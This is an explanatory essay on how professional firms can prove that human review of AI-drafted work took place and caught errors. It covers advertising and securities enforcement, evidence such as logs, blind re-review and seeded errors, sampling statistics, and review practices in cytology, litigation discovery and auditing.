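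People who are given responsibility don't always feel responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system left each person with six, four, two or one of the possible actions, plus the option to reject them all. After the last emergency, which always ended in a crash, people left with one action felt less morally responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

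The participants were not professionals and had nothing real at stake. They also rated their own responsibility, so the experiment can't show whom a client or a court would blame. But it is relevant to the idea that a signer will check because she is liable. A reviewer whose only practical option is to approve may keep all of her legal liability but lose much of the sense of responsibility that was supposed to make her careful. Faas and colleagues found that some restriction doesn't weaken that sense if a meaningful choice remains. In a consultancy, a reviewer would have such a choice if she could hold back a report without having to justify the delay to the sales team.

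### When the claim of review is itself false

A firm can also be liable for what it said about its review, even if the work turns out to be correct. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. Britain's advertising code requires them to hold documentary evidence first. A firm that advertises "every output is reviewed by an attorney" should therefore already have evidence, beyond a written policy, that attorneys review every output.

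The FTC also looks at what an advertisement implies to reasonable customers. If they take "reviewed by an expert" to mean that the expert checked the facts, the firm needs evidence for that meaning too. So a firm that literally promises only that a review took place could need evidence of what the review achieved. No court seems to have applied this reasoning to human review of AI, and a firm would reply that "reviewed" promises no particular result.

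The FTC has acted on other claims about AI. In an order finalised in 2025, it required DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's work. It also acted against Workado, which advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when, according to the FTC, tests had found it 53% accurate on general text. A firm that advertised an error rate for its human review without measuring it would be making the same mistake as Workado.

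The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects American investors, has pursued companies that claimed work was automated when people were doing much of it. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for drive-through restaurants, because most orders needed human help. Three months later it accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by describing purchases as automated when contractors completed them by hand.

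A false claim of human review is the reverse of this deception, with the firm saying a person did work that only a machine did. The same legal principle should apply, since in both cases the firm misdescribes how it produces what it sells. But the SEC's rules protect investors, and many law firms and consultancies are partnerships with no public shareholders, so a client would more often have to rely on consumer law, the contract or a claim for misrepresentation.

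As of December 2026, there seems to be no public case of an authority penalising a professional firm for falsely telling clients that people had reviewed AI output. The lawsuit over Cigna's medical directors comes close, but private customers brought it and it is undecided. Courts do punish lawyers for false assurances of accuracy, as in the English case with the unchecked statement of truth, but the lawyers gave those assurances to the court, not to clients.

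The nearest precedent is an audit case that didn't involve AI. In May 2024 the SEC charged the American audit firm BF Borgers and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings. According to the SEC, staff copied old audit files and changed the dates, and the files falsely showed that the lead partner and a second reviewer had approved the work. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, without admitting the findings. The SEC could prove this partly because auditors must keep detailed files of who reviewed what. If a consultancy keeps no such files, a false claim of review is harder to prove, but the consultancy would also struggle to show that a true one was true.

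## What evidence shows that a review happened and worked

A firm that reviews its AI output may still struggle to prove it to a client. It could show a policy, a log of approvals or the results of a test, but these prove very different things. *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates American auditors, ranks ways of testing whether a company's internal checks work by how much evidence they usually give. Asking people about a check gives the least evidence and is never sufficient alone. Watching them do the check gives more, inspecting the documents it produces gives more still, and doing the check again gives the most.

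The table applies a similar order to human review, running roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | Promise it supports | What it can show | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Procedure | The firm has designed a review | Write it and ignore it |
| Sign-off | Answerability, and weakly the act | Who accepted the work | Click without reading |
| Time spent | Act | Whether a proper review was possible | Leave the document open |
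| Sources opened | Act | Which sources the reviewer can't have checked | Open them without reading |
| Edits made | Act | Someone worked on the text | Reword a few sentences |
| Override rate against known error rate | Act, and weakly the effect | Whether the reviewer changes far too little or too much | Make harmless changes at the expected rate |
| Blind re-review of a sample | Effect | How many errors remain | Pick the sample or a lenient re-reviewer |
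| Catch rate on seeded errors | Effect | How many planted errors the reviewer finds | Plant easy errors or warn the reviewer |
| Later outcomes | Effect, and answerability if the firm pays | Which errors caused trouble | Hard to fake, but easy not to look for |

Later outcomes are the hardest kind of evidence to rank. A court ruling that a cited case doesn't exist is excellent evidence that a review failed. Most clients never check the sources, though, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a review worked. Outcomes are strong evidence of how well review works only where someone records them systematically, as Swedish hospitals do with cancers that screening missed.

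The measurements near the bottom of the table tell a client little about answerability, which depends on the contract.

### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking whether an organisation has the effective oversight that the EU AI Act will require. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the overseer is adequately trained and knows people tend to trust AI too much, and that the system has a stop button. The other way is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set period while someone records whether they notice its faulty outputs and override the outputs they should.

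Checklists cost firms little money, but a firm can tick every box while its reviewers miss most errors. The Pakistani physicians who took a 20-hour course on AI would have met a checklist's training requirement, yet faulty advice still lowered their scores. It is also unclear where a checklist should end, because someone can always add another item about reviewers' skills or shift lengths.

An empirical test measures what the client cares about, but it requires people who can design and interpret experiments, and a result for one kind of task may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often a firm should repeat the test after it updates the software or changes its staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test if the results aren't clear enough. However, a firm that has ticked every item may see no need for a test, so it would do better to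 test a small sample anyway.

They also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can later defend almost any arrangement as the best possible. The remedy is to set the target before measuring. *Human review*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, calls for a test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

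### Records that a review leaves behind

Confirming that someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness", according to a summary of a PCAOB alert in *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* (2013) by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms. An auditor normally looks for the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate discrepancies, and for what the reviewer concluded.

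The ICO is also sceptical of clicks as evidence of review. In its *meaningful human involvement*, which covers automated recruitment, a manager rubber-stamps the rejection of low-scoring candidates, and the ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions. It adds that a successful candidate in the same process may get a careful human assessment. A firm that shows a client one well-documented review has therefore given little evidence of how it made its other decisions.

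Records of time spent are more useful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 attempts with usable results. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

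Some of those extra minutes were probably spent repairing the defect, and a document can be open without anyone reading it. A long review time is therefore only weak evidence of care, but a very short one is strong evidence that the review wasn't careful. Similarly, under *AS 2201*, auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a check isn't working than to conclude that it is.

Keystroke counts would be misleading evidence of a review. Participants spent 62% of the task without typing when they fixed the hidden defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time, which activity-tracking software would record as idleness.

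A log of the sources a reviewer opened is more specific evidence, because it shows which statements she can't have checked against their source. In *Counting the Bandages*, a language model reviewed financial briefs in which the experimenter had planted wrong figures. The model missed 16 of them, all in reviews where it never looked up a line that would have exposed the error. It corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it did look up such a line.

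A log that records only "tests run" or "sources opened" doesn't show whether those checks could have found the error. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks, but produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they didn't realise what the evidence meant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

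Edits have the same weakness, because a reviewer can edit a faulty message without correcting the fault, as the doctors did. The ICO recommends logging each override with the reason for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, suggesting that reviewers give a reason when they agree with the AI and that the firm audit a sample of those agreements for rubber-stamping. This is sensible because the errors a reviewer misses are in work she approved. She could paste "checked, no issues" every time, but if she has to cite the source page that supports a figure, someone else can check that page.

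The override rate is informative when the firm knows how often the AI is wrong. With the earlier figures of a 2% error rate and an 80% detection rate, a reviewer should correct about 16 of 1,000 statements. If errors are independent, such a reviewer has about a one in ten million chance of correcting none, so a reviewer who corrects none is almost certainly not finding 80% of the errors.

If a reviewer changes 100 statements, the AI may have become worse, or she may be rewriting statements that were right, so the number alone doesn't justify advertising how rigorous the firm's reviewers are. The firm can find out which by having someone check a sample of her changes against the sources. If most of the original statements were wrong, the firm has a bad tool and should fix or replace it.

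All these records can be altered later. In April 2016, the PCAOB issued an alert about auditors improperly changing their files in connection with its inspections, according to CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016). Records that software creates during the review, and that neither the reviewer nor her manager can edit, are harder to tamper with than a form she fills in afterwards.

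### Questioning the person who signed

A client who can't see the firm's logs can still ask the signer about the work. When auditors follow a transaction through a company, they ask the staff at each important step what the procedures require. Similarly, a hospital manager could ask the consultant who signed the nurse-staffing report which source supports the nurse-to-bed ratio, what she changed in the draft, and which number she trusts least. A consultant who had only scrolled through the report for twenty seconds would struggle to answer.

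The conversation might take half an hour. Its main weakness is that the consultant can study the report the night before, so good answers show that she understands it now but don't show that she reviewed it before delivery. She may also have missed an error even if she understands the report well.

Asking the reviewer how confident she is would add almost nothing. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants left the hidden defect unfixed in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Participants who caught one defect and missed another usually said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. However, this compared each participant's ratings only with her own, and reviewers would probably stop answering honestly if their employer judged them by the ratings.

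STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission for 2027 to have a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee, in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The video is close to oral questioning but is a weaker test, because nobody can ask a follow-up question and the author may be reading a script that AI wrote.

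### Blind re-review and the rule of three

To find out how many errors remain in its work, a firm has to check some of it again. For example, the consultancy could estimate how many false statements were in the reports it delivered last quarter through a blind re-review, in which a second reviewer checks some of the reports without knowing what the first one decided.

1. It defines an item as one checkable statement, and an error as a statement that its source doesn't support.
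2. It draws 300 statements at random from all the quarter's reports.
3. It removes the first reviewer's name, comments and verdict, and gives the statements and their sources to someone who didn't work on the reports.
4. She checks each statement, and a third person settles any doubtful cases.
5. The firm counts the errors and calculates the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with the count.

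Suppose she finds no errors. If the true error rate is q, the chance that 300 random statements are all correct is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1%, that chance is about 4.9%. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if n randomly chosen items contain no errors, the rate is below about 3/n with the same confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. If she finds one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and she would need to check about 475 statements in total with no other errors to bring it back to 1%.

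The sample size needed hardly depends on how much the firm produces. A random sample of 300 statements gives practically the same limit whether the firm delivered 30,000 or 300,000. Checking them at three minutes each takes 15 hours, which a large consultancy can easily spare.

The client should ask what the firm counted. As the earlier formula showed, a 1% error rate per statement can still leave an error in about 63% of 100-statement reports. To claim that fewer than 1% of its *reports* contain an error, a firm needs 300 clean reports, which takes far more work than checking 300 statements. The items also need to be independent. If all 300 statements come from three reports, they are weak evidence about the other reports. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that 140 clean AI-written briefs put the error rate below 2.1%, but calls this generous because the briefs covered only 20 sets of company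 filings.

The calculation also assumes that the re-reviewer would catch any error in the sample, which is a lot to assume because the first reviewer has already missed every error in delivered work. In the earlier example of easy and hard errors, a second reviewer found only 40% of what the first had missed. If the same is true here, finding no errors in 300 statements supports an upper limit of about 2.5% on the real error rate, not 1%. The firm can bring that limit closer to 1% by giving the re-reviewer more time than the first reviewer had and asking her to recalculate figures from the original data.

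A clean sample doesn't show that the review achieved anything, either. Under the American standards that CAQ summarises, an auditor can't infer that a check works merely because other tests found no misstatements. In one part of the experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer checked every line of 20 briefs that another model had drafted, and corrected nothing because the drafts contained no errors. The client would have received equally accurate briefs without the review. To show that the review worked, a firm also has to check a sample of drafts from before the review. If 2% of statements are wrong before review and 0.4% afterwards, the review has removed 80% of the errors.

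*Counting the Bandages* also uses the rule of three to decide when a firm may stop reviewing. If the firm can accept skipping review once the share of defective drafts is below q, it first needs about 3/q audited drafts of that kind with no defects. The exact number is ln 20 / −ln(1 − q). In the paper's example, q is about 0.85%, which requires 352 defect-free drafts. The paper's experiment used a language model as the reviewer, so it isn't direct evidence about how people review, but the arithmetic is the same whoever does the checking. A firm that switches to a different AI model would presumably have to restart the count.

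### Seeded errors and the detection rate

Seeding measures a reviewer's performance directly by placing known errors in the material and counting how many she finds. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, describes the core steps, which are to establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, and introduce one known change. The ICO's options include a related exercise called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

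In the nurse-staffing report, someone might change the number of beds on a ward from 28 to 38 in the reviewer's copy, record the change in a register she can't see, and send the report through the normal process. After her review, that person would note whether she found the error, restore the correct number and check the final text against the register. The firm must not skip this last check, because a planted error that reaches the client could do as much harm as a real one. If the firm can't guarantee that the error will be removed, it should use copies of old reports instead, although a reviewer may recognise those as a test.

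Suppose the firm plants 50 errors over a year and the reviewer finds 40. Her measured detection rate, d, is 80%, but with only 50 errors, luck matters. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where n is the number of planted errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(d + z²/2n ± z√(d(1 − d)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a reviewer finds 40 out of 50 errors, the estimated range for her detection rate is about 67% to 89%. If the AI gets 2% of statements wrong and errors are independent, between 20% and 48% of her 100-statement reports still contain an error. Finding 160 out of 200 would narrow the range for her detection rate to between 74% and 85%.

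Planted errors may also be unlike real ones, and detection rates vary widely with the kind of error planted. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught 89% of the errors in which one company's figure had replaced another's, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed one hidden defect 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time. A firm could therefore get an impressive detection rate by planting mostly errors that leave duplicates.

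The firm should plant the kinds of error that the AI has actually made, in similar proportions, and publish the results for each kind separately. These should include omissions, which the firm can plant by deleting a risk or a caveat. To test how well the planted errors represent the real ones, Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI that writes and tests software, proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by her miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of one means that the planted errors are a fair guide to how often she misses real ones. To find her miss rate on the AI's own errors, the firm needs a thorough independent check of some drafts, something like the blind re-review.

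The estimate of how many errors remain can change considerably with the ratio of the reviewer's miss rate for real errors to her miss rate for planted ones. Suppose she misses 20% of planted errors and has corrected 24 real ones. If the ratio is one, she also misses 20% of real errors, so the drafts contained about 30 and six remain. If the ratio is two, she misses 40% of real errors, so the drafts contained about 40 and 16 remain.

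### Using the measures together

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective human review and an indicator for each. His paper reports no experiment, and nobody has yet shown that the indicators predict good reviews, but a firm could measure most of them.

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of seeded errors the reviewer finds without AI help |
| Time | Typical review time against the time available, and the length of the queue |
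| Information | Gaps in the records of what the reviewer had in front of her |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions where she recorded a view before seeing the AI's, and how often the two differed |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded errors over time, and override rate against the AI's measured error rate |
| Independence | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest |
| Authority to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills |

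The indicators are more useful together. A reviewer who finds 80% of planted errors in a quiet test but 40% in her normal queue probably has too much work. If she finds 40% in both, she may lack the skill, and a shorter queue won't help much. Neither the sign-offs nor the override rate alone would show the difference.

Reporting lines and registers are closer to checklist items, and a firm could have them in order even if its reviewers were unwilling to object. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the AI should not harm the career of a reviewer whom the firm judges by throughput. An inspector could check for such harm by comparing the promotions and workloads of reviewers who often hold work back with those of reviewers who rarely do.

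### How measurement affects reviewers and clients

People may work differently when they know someone is measuring them. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They did extra checks about as often as before, but they aimed the checks better and understood the results better. One participant said the feedback had made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the improvement.

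A firm that measures its reviewers for one week and advertises the result for the whole year would therefore probably overstate its detection rate. Extra alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

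It is better to plant errors throughout the year than all at once, so that reviewers always work under test conditions. Spreading them out also distorts the error rate less, which matters because people find common errors more easily than rare ones. Suppose a reviewer checks 60,000 statements a year, of which 120 are wrong. Planting 50 errors over the year raises the total number of errors by about 40%. Planting all 50 in one month, when she would normally see ten real errors, makes errors six times as common that month.

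Reviewers may also learn what the planted errors look like. Ghanem recommends keeping the test sets secret and changing them regularly, and *AS 2201* tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so companies can't predict them. A reviewer could still score well by flagging everything doubtful. To catch this, the firm should also count how often she "corrects" statements it knows are right. This gives h, the rate of harmful changes in the earlier formula.

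Staff can reasonably object that logging every pause and click amounts to surveillance. A manager may also use the logs to make people work faster, as the former Cigna doctor says happened to her. The most intrusive measures seem to be among the least useful. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements, heartbeats and breathing, and found that none of these reliably distinguished people who fixed the defect from people who missed it. Re-review and seeding need much less monitoring because they test the reviewer's work instead of tracking every minute of the day.

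The firm can also report results for a team instead of a person. This is more private and also fairer, since individual scores from a small test are unreliable. If ten reviewers split 50 planted errors equally, someone who finds four of her five could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%. If the team's result is poor, the firm will have to investigate, and it should check workloads and access to sources before it blames anyone.

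Confidentiality is harder to overcome. A law firm can't give an outsider 300 passages of client advice without permission, and removing the names may not hide whose merger or lawsuit they concern. If client restrictions and conflicts of interest allow, the firm can have a lawyer who didn't work on the matters do the re-review, and publish only the method and the counts. It can also test reviewers on invented files. In both cases, the client still has to trust the firm's counts unless someone independent can inspect how the firm got them. Whether they can depends on the contract and on who does the inspecting. Laboratories that screen cervical smears, lawyers who search large sets of documents for litigation, and auditors also handle confidential material, and they already test their reviewers in some of these ways.

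## Fields that already test their reviewers

In the United States, federal regulations limit how many slides a person who screens cervical smears may examine in a day. A colleague re-examines some of the slides she called normal, and she takes an examination every year. Few consultancies apply such rules to the people who check their AI drafts. Litigation, auditing and breast screening have their own tests of human review. People in each of these fields have had to work out how much a reviewer misses, but firms that advertise human review seldom say how much their own reviewers miss.

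### Cervical smears

A screener, or cytotechnologist, looks through a microscope for a few abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones. She passes anything suspicious to a pathologist. If she calls a slide negative, the laboratory usually reports that result without a second look, so a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years.

American laboratories came under scrutiny after a front-page Wall Street Journal article on 2 November 1987. According to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative reporters, the article found laboratory "sweatshops" and lax procedures, with about one in four cancers undetected. Its reporter, Walt Bogdanich, won a Pulitzer Prize for the series in 1988. *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection*, a 1989 JAMA article, cautioned that screening had not eradicated cervical cancer anywhere, though it reduced illness and deaths.

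A 1989 inspection of a Californian laboratory found that it had misdiagnosed 21% of 1,103 randomly selected Pap smears, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lab Offers to Pay for Reanalysis of Pap Smears*. The laboratory closed, and its affiliate wrote to nearly 15,000 doctors offering to have their patients' smears read again. A doctor who received a false negative had no way of knowing it was wrong, but the random sample exposed the problem.

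Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, and regulators began enforcing them in September 1992. The main cytology rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, requires a senior pathologist to set an individual daily workload limit for each screener, based on her measured performance, and to reassess it at least every six months.

No screener may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, which allows just under five minutes a slide. Roberson (2012) emphasises in a submission to a federal advisory committee that the rule forbids laboratories to use this maximum as a performance target. In August, New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed standards with a lower maximum of 80 gynaecological slides, or six minutes each.

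Before reporting results, the laboratory must re-examine at least 10% of the cases its screeners call negative, including some chosen at random and some from women at high risk. When a woman turns out to have cancer or a high-grade abnormality, the laboratory must also look again at her negative smears from the previous five years.

Screeners also take an annual test, usually ten slides in two hours, with a pass mark of 90%. A screener who calls a cancer normal fails. After a second failure, someone must re-examine all her new slides until she passes. After a third, she must stop screening until she has had more training and passed another test. Nationwide testing began only in 2005, 17 years after Congress passed the law.

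Slides count differently toward the daily limit when a machine selects which parts a person examines. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields and finds nothing abnormal. If she sees an abnormality, she must read the whole slide, which then counts as one and a half. She can examine 200 slides a day if none need a full reading, but only 125 if 30% do, because the average slide then counts as 0.8. A screener whose employer values output therefore has some reason to report no abnormalities in the selected fields.

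The federal rule sets no separate limit for AI. It requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions, and official guidance allows more than 100 slides only if the product's labelling permits it. For slides that a person must read in full, the limit remains 100. The same applies to newer systems, such as one the Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2024, in which AI picks out images of cells from a scanned slide. The limit for such a product depends on its label, so it matters how well the manufacturer tested people using it at the speed the label allows.

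Re-examining a random 10% of the slides a screener called negative is better for measuring her accuracy than for protecting patients. The sample contains only about a tenth of the slides she wrongly called negative, and the colleague who re-examines them may miss some of those because the re-examination isn't blind.

Gill (2012), in a comment to the same advisory committee, describes a laboratory that re-examined 200,000 Pap tests in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. That is about 3,000 tests per screener if they were evenly divided. If every screener missed one abnormal slide per thousand tests, each would have only a 5% chance of a clean record, and about three of the 65 would have one. So either half the staff were extraordinarily accurate or the re-examination was poor. Gill argues that laboratories should adjust their figures for the errors that re-examination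 misses.

Ten slides are also too few to measure a screener's accuracy precisely. The real scoring is more complicated, but if nine right answers were enough to pass, a screener who classifies 90% of slides correctly would fail about one test in four, and one who classifies 80% correctly would pass more than a third of the time.

Professional bodies opposed the 1988 law. According to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993), they argued that the laboratories behind the scandal lacked professional accreditation. This critical article also mocks a requirement for dermatologists to prove three times a year that they can tell red from orange. *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992) sets out the main dispute. Supporters expected fewer missed cancers and fewer deaths, while opponents expected more expensive tests. If higher prices led women to have fewer tests, the drop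 in screening could have offset the benefit of reading tests more accurately. It is hard to tell how many cancers the rules have prevented, because screening technology changed over the same decades.

### Documents in a lawsuit

In a process called discovery, each side in American litigation normally has to give the other the relevant documents it holds. The lawyers may have to find a few thousand relevant documents among millions. They can easily judge the documents they find, but they don't see any they overlooked.

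Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how much lawyers missed when searching for relevant documents. Two lawyers were defending a large corporate lawsuit that involved almost 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. They wrote 51 requests for information, which two paralegals turned into keyword searches. The lawyers insisted on finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, and could ask for new searches until they were satisfied that they had.

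Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the collection that the searches had not retrieved but that seemed likely to contain relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests measured, the searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents, with a range from 3% to 79%. These figures are upper limits, because the unsampled parts may have contained more relevant documents.

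The lawyers were probably overconfident because they saw only the retrieved documents, 79% of which were relevant. The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different words. A search for "accident" misses a letter about an "unfortunate situation". Blair and Maron had the lawyers do the searching themselves on five requests, and it made no statistically significant difference.

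The experiment tested keyword searches. Salton (1986), a critic of Blair and Maron's conclusions, considered the system's operations typical of automatic text search at the time. The experiment provides little evidence about people who read every page, but reading every page turned out to be less reliable than many lawyers assumed. In 2010, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two teams re-review 5,000 documents from a large review that lawyers had already completed. Of the documents the original lawyers had marked as relevant, one team marked only 49% as relevant and the other only 54%. Some of these disagreements were about what "relevant" means, so not all of them were mistakes.

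Grossman and Cormack compared people with software in 2011, using results from a government-run research exercise. Teams whose software learned from human decisions found 77% of the relevant documents on average, while people who read everything found 59%. About 85% of the documents the software teams selected were relevant, compared with 32% for the manual reviewers. The study covered only five topics and used two of the most successful software teams, one of them led by Cormack, so it is better evidence of what good software could do than of what a typical law firm would achieve.

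Lawyers now commonly check such a search with an elusion test. They take a random sample of the documents they have discarded and count how many are relevant. This share, the elusion rate, lets them estimate recall, the share of all relevant documents that they found:

recall = F / (F + eD)

Here F is the number of relevant documents found, D is the number discarded and e is the elusion rate. If lawyers find 8,000 relevant documents and discard 92,000, and 2% of a sample from the discards are relevant, they have missed about 1,840 and their recall is about 81%.

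A review can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. Suppose that 400 documents in a collection the size of Blair and Maron's are relevant, and the lawyers find 80. Only 0.8% of the discarded documents are relevant, but recall is just 20%. A random sample of 300 discards would contain no relevant documents about 9% of the time. A client should therefore ask for the estimated recall and its margin of error as well as the elusion rate.

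The court in a price-fixing case about broiler chickens set out a stricter test in 2018. For each company that used software to select documents, an expert had to re-review 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded. The expert could not know which group each document came from. The court required a similar test from companies that had people read every document.

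Lawyers apply the same method to language models. They write instructions describing what is relevant, try them on documents that people have already judged, revise them and run the model on the whole collection. The elusion test still works because it depends only on the contents of the discard pile. But the lawyers need a fresh sample for the final test, since they have adjusted the instructions to suit the documents already judged. They should also repeat the test if they change the model or the instructions. The model's written reasons may help a reviewer understand its decisions, but they don't show how many relevant documents it discarded.

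The method has weak points even when the lawyers do it properly. The company being sued usually has its own lawyers judge the sample, and they may define relevance narrowly. A search with 80% recall can still miss the one email that would have decided the case. Courts generally ask only for a reasonable search.

### What auditors ask about a manager's review

Auditors of large American companies have had to examine their clients' internal checks since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Many of these checks consist of a manager looking over figures and signing them. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) defines management review controls as reviews in which knowledgeable people examine aggregated financial information or estimates precisely enough to detect misstatements.

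The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board distinguishes whether a check, such as a manager's review, would work if competent people carried it out as prescribed (design effectiveness) from whether it works that way in practice (operating effectiveness). Because the manager's signature proves little, auditors ask what she was looking for and what would have made her investigate.

A finance director might compare monthly sales of $200 million with the budget and investigate any difference above 5%, or $10 million. If an error of $4 million is large enough to mislead investors, she could miss it every month, however carefully she reads. She may also miss two large errors if one region overstates its sales by $12 million and another understates them by $11 million, because the errors mostly cancel out. The CAQ lists the level of aggregation and the criteria for investigation among the factors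 that determine a review's precision. Another factor is how predictable the figures are, because the comparison is less useful when the budget is inaccurate.

The auditor then examines how the director dealt with particular differences. If she relied on a computer-generated report, the auditor may also have to test whether it was complete and accurate. A guide by the accounting firm BDO advises managers to keep records of their judgements, including evidence against their conclusions. Such records would also be useful in a review of AI work, because a reviewer who records only supporting evidence could have copied it from the draft.

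Such records are expensive. Fogarty and colleagues conducted 32 interviews with staff from eight companies and their auditors. Most believed the law had improved financial reporting, but they thought the demands for more documentation had reached the point of diminishing returns. Company staff said that each detailed explanation of a judgement led auditors to ask for more. The people interviewed bear the cost of these rules, and the study included no regulators, but the complaint is plausible because a longer form doesn't make a vague judgement more precise.

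Audit firms also review their own work, and these reviews can fail too. A second partner who is not on the team, the engagement quality reviewer, must evaluate the team's most important judgements before the firm issues its report. In December 2013, the PCAOB reported that these reviewers should have caught the deficiencies its inspectors found in a number of audits. Firms' written methods were generally consistent with the standard, but their reviews did not always meet it.

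### Whether audit firms' own AI meets the standard

An audit firm that uses AI could ask itself the same questions it asks clients: what should a reviewer look for in the output, how large an error would she notice, and what has she followed up? Regulators don't yet clearly require firms to give answers in that form.

In the United States, the PCAOB amended its standards in 2024 to cover technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to analyse electronic information. According to the Federal Register notice (2024), the changes should make auditors less likely to issue a report without enough evidence. The amendments don't specifically cover AI, according to CalCPA, California's society of accountants. The audit-software vendor Fieldguide says the PCAOB has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI. In November 2025, PCAOB member Christina Ho said that the regulator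 had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear principles for validating models, documenting their use and controlling quality (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025).

The general rules on evidence and supervision still apply. Going Concern reported that firms had told the PCAOB they used generative AI for administrative documents and first drafts of memos. Those uses carry less risk than the evidence-gathering agents that EY announced in 2026.

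Britain's Financial Reporting Council gives more detailed advice in its March 2026 guidance, which leaves the extent of human review to professional judgement. Two of its examples lead to very different reviews. In the first, AI summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings, and the auditor must still read the minutes to check that the summary is complete and accurate, which is close to doing the work again.

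In the second example, AI scores a company's sales contracts for the risk of accounting errors, and auditors test the high-scoring ones. Nobody has to check each contract's score. The auditor considers whether the overall result fits what she knows about the company, and the firm relies mainly on tests it ran before releasing the tool. A few badly scored contracts among thousands wouldn't change the overall result, so her review would be too imprecise to pass if it were a client's only check.

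The FRC doesn't present that review as the main safeguard, and auditors may do other work on the same sales figures. The FRC also tells staff to watch for signs that the remaining contracts are riskier than expected. But the example doesn't include a routine sample of the low-scoring contracts during each audit, which an elusion test would add. If the tool gave low scores to 3,000 contracts and an auditor found six risky ones in a random sample of 300, the auditor could estimate that the tool had missed about 60.

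The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the six largest British audit firms formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly tracked how many teams used the popular tools, often for licensing. One firm had targets for use, which could reward staff for using a tool whether or not it improved the audit.

The firms supplied this information from April 2024, when their generative AI was mainly assistants such as chatbots. They did test tools before release, and may have started monitoring quality since then. The finding is therefore weak evidence about their AI in late 2026, but it shows that the largest audit firms introduced automated tools widely before they could measure the effect on their work.

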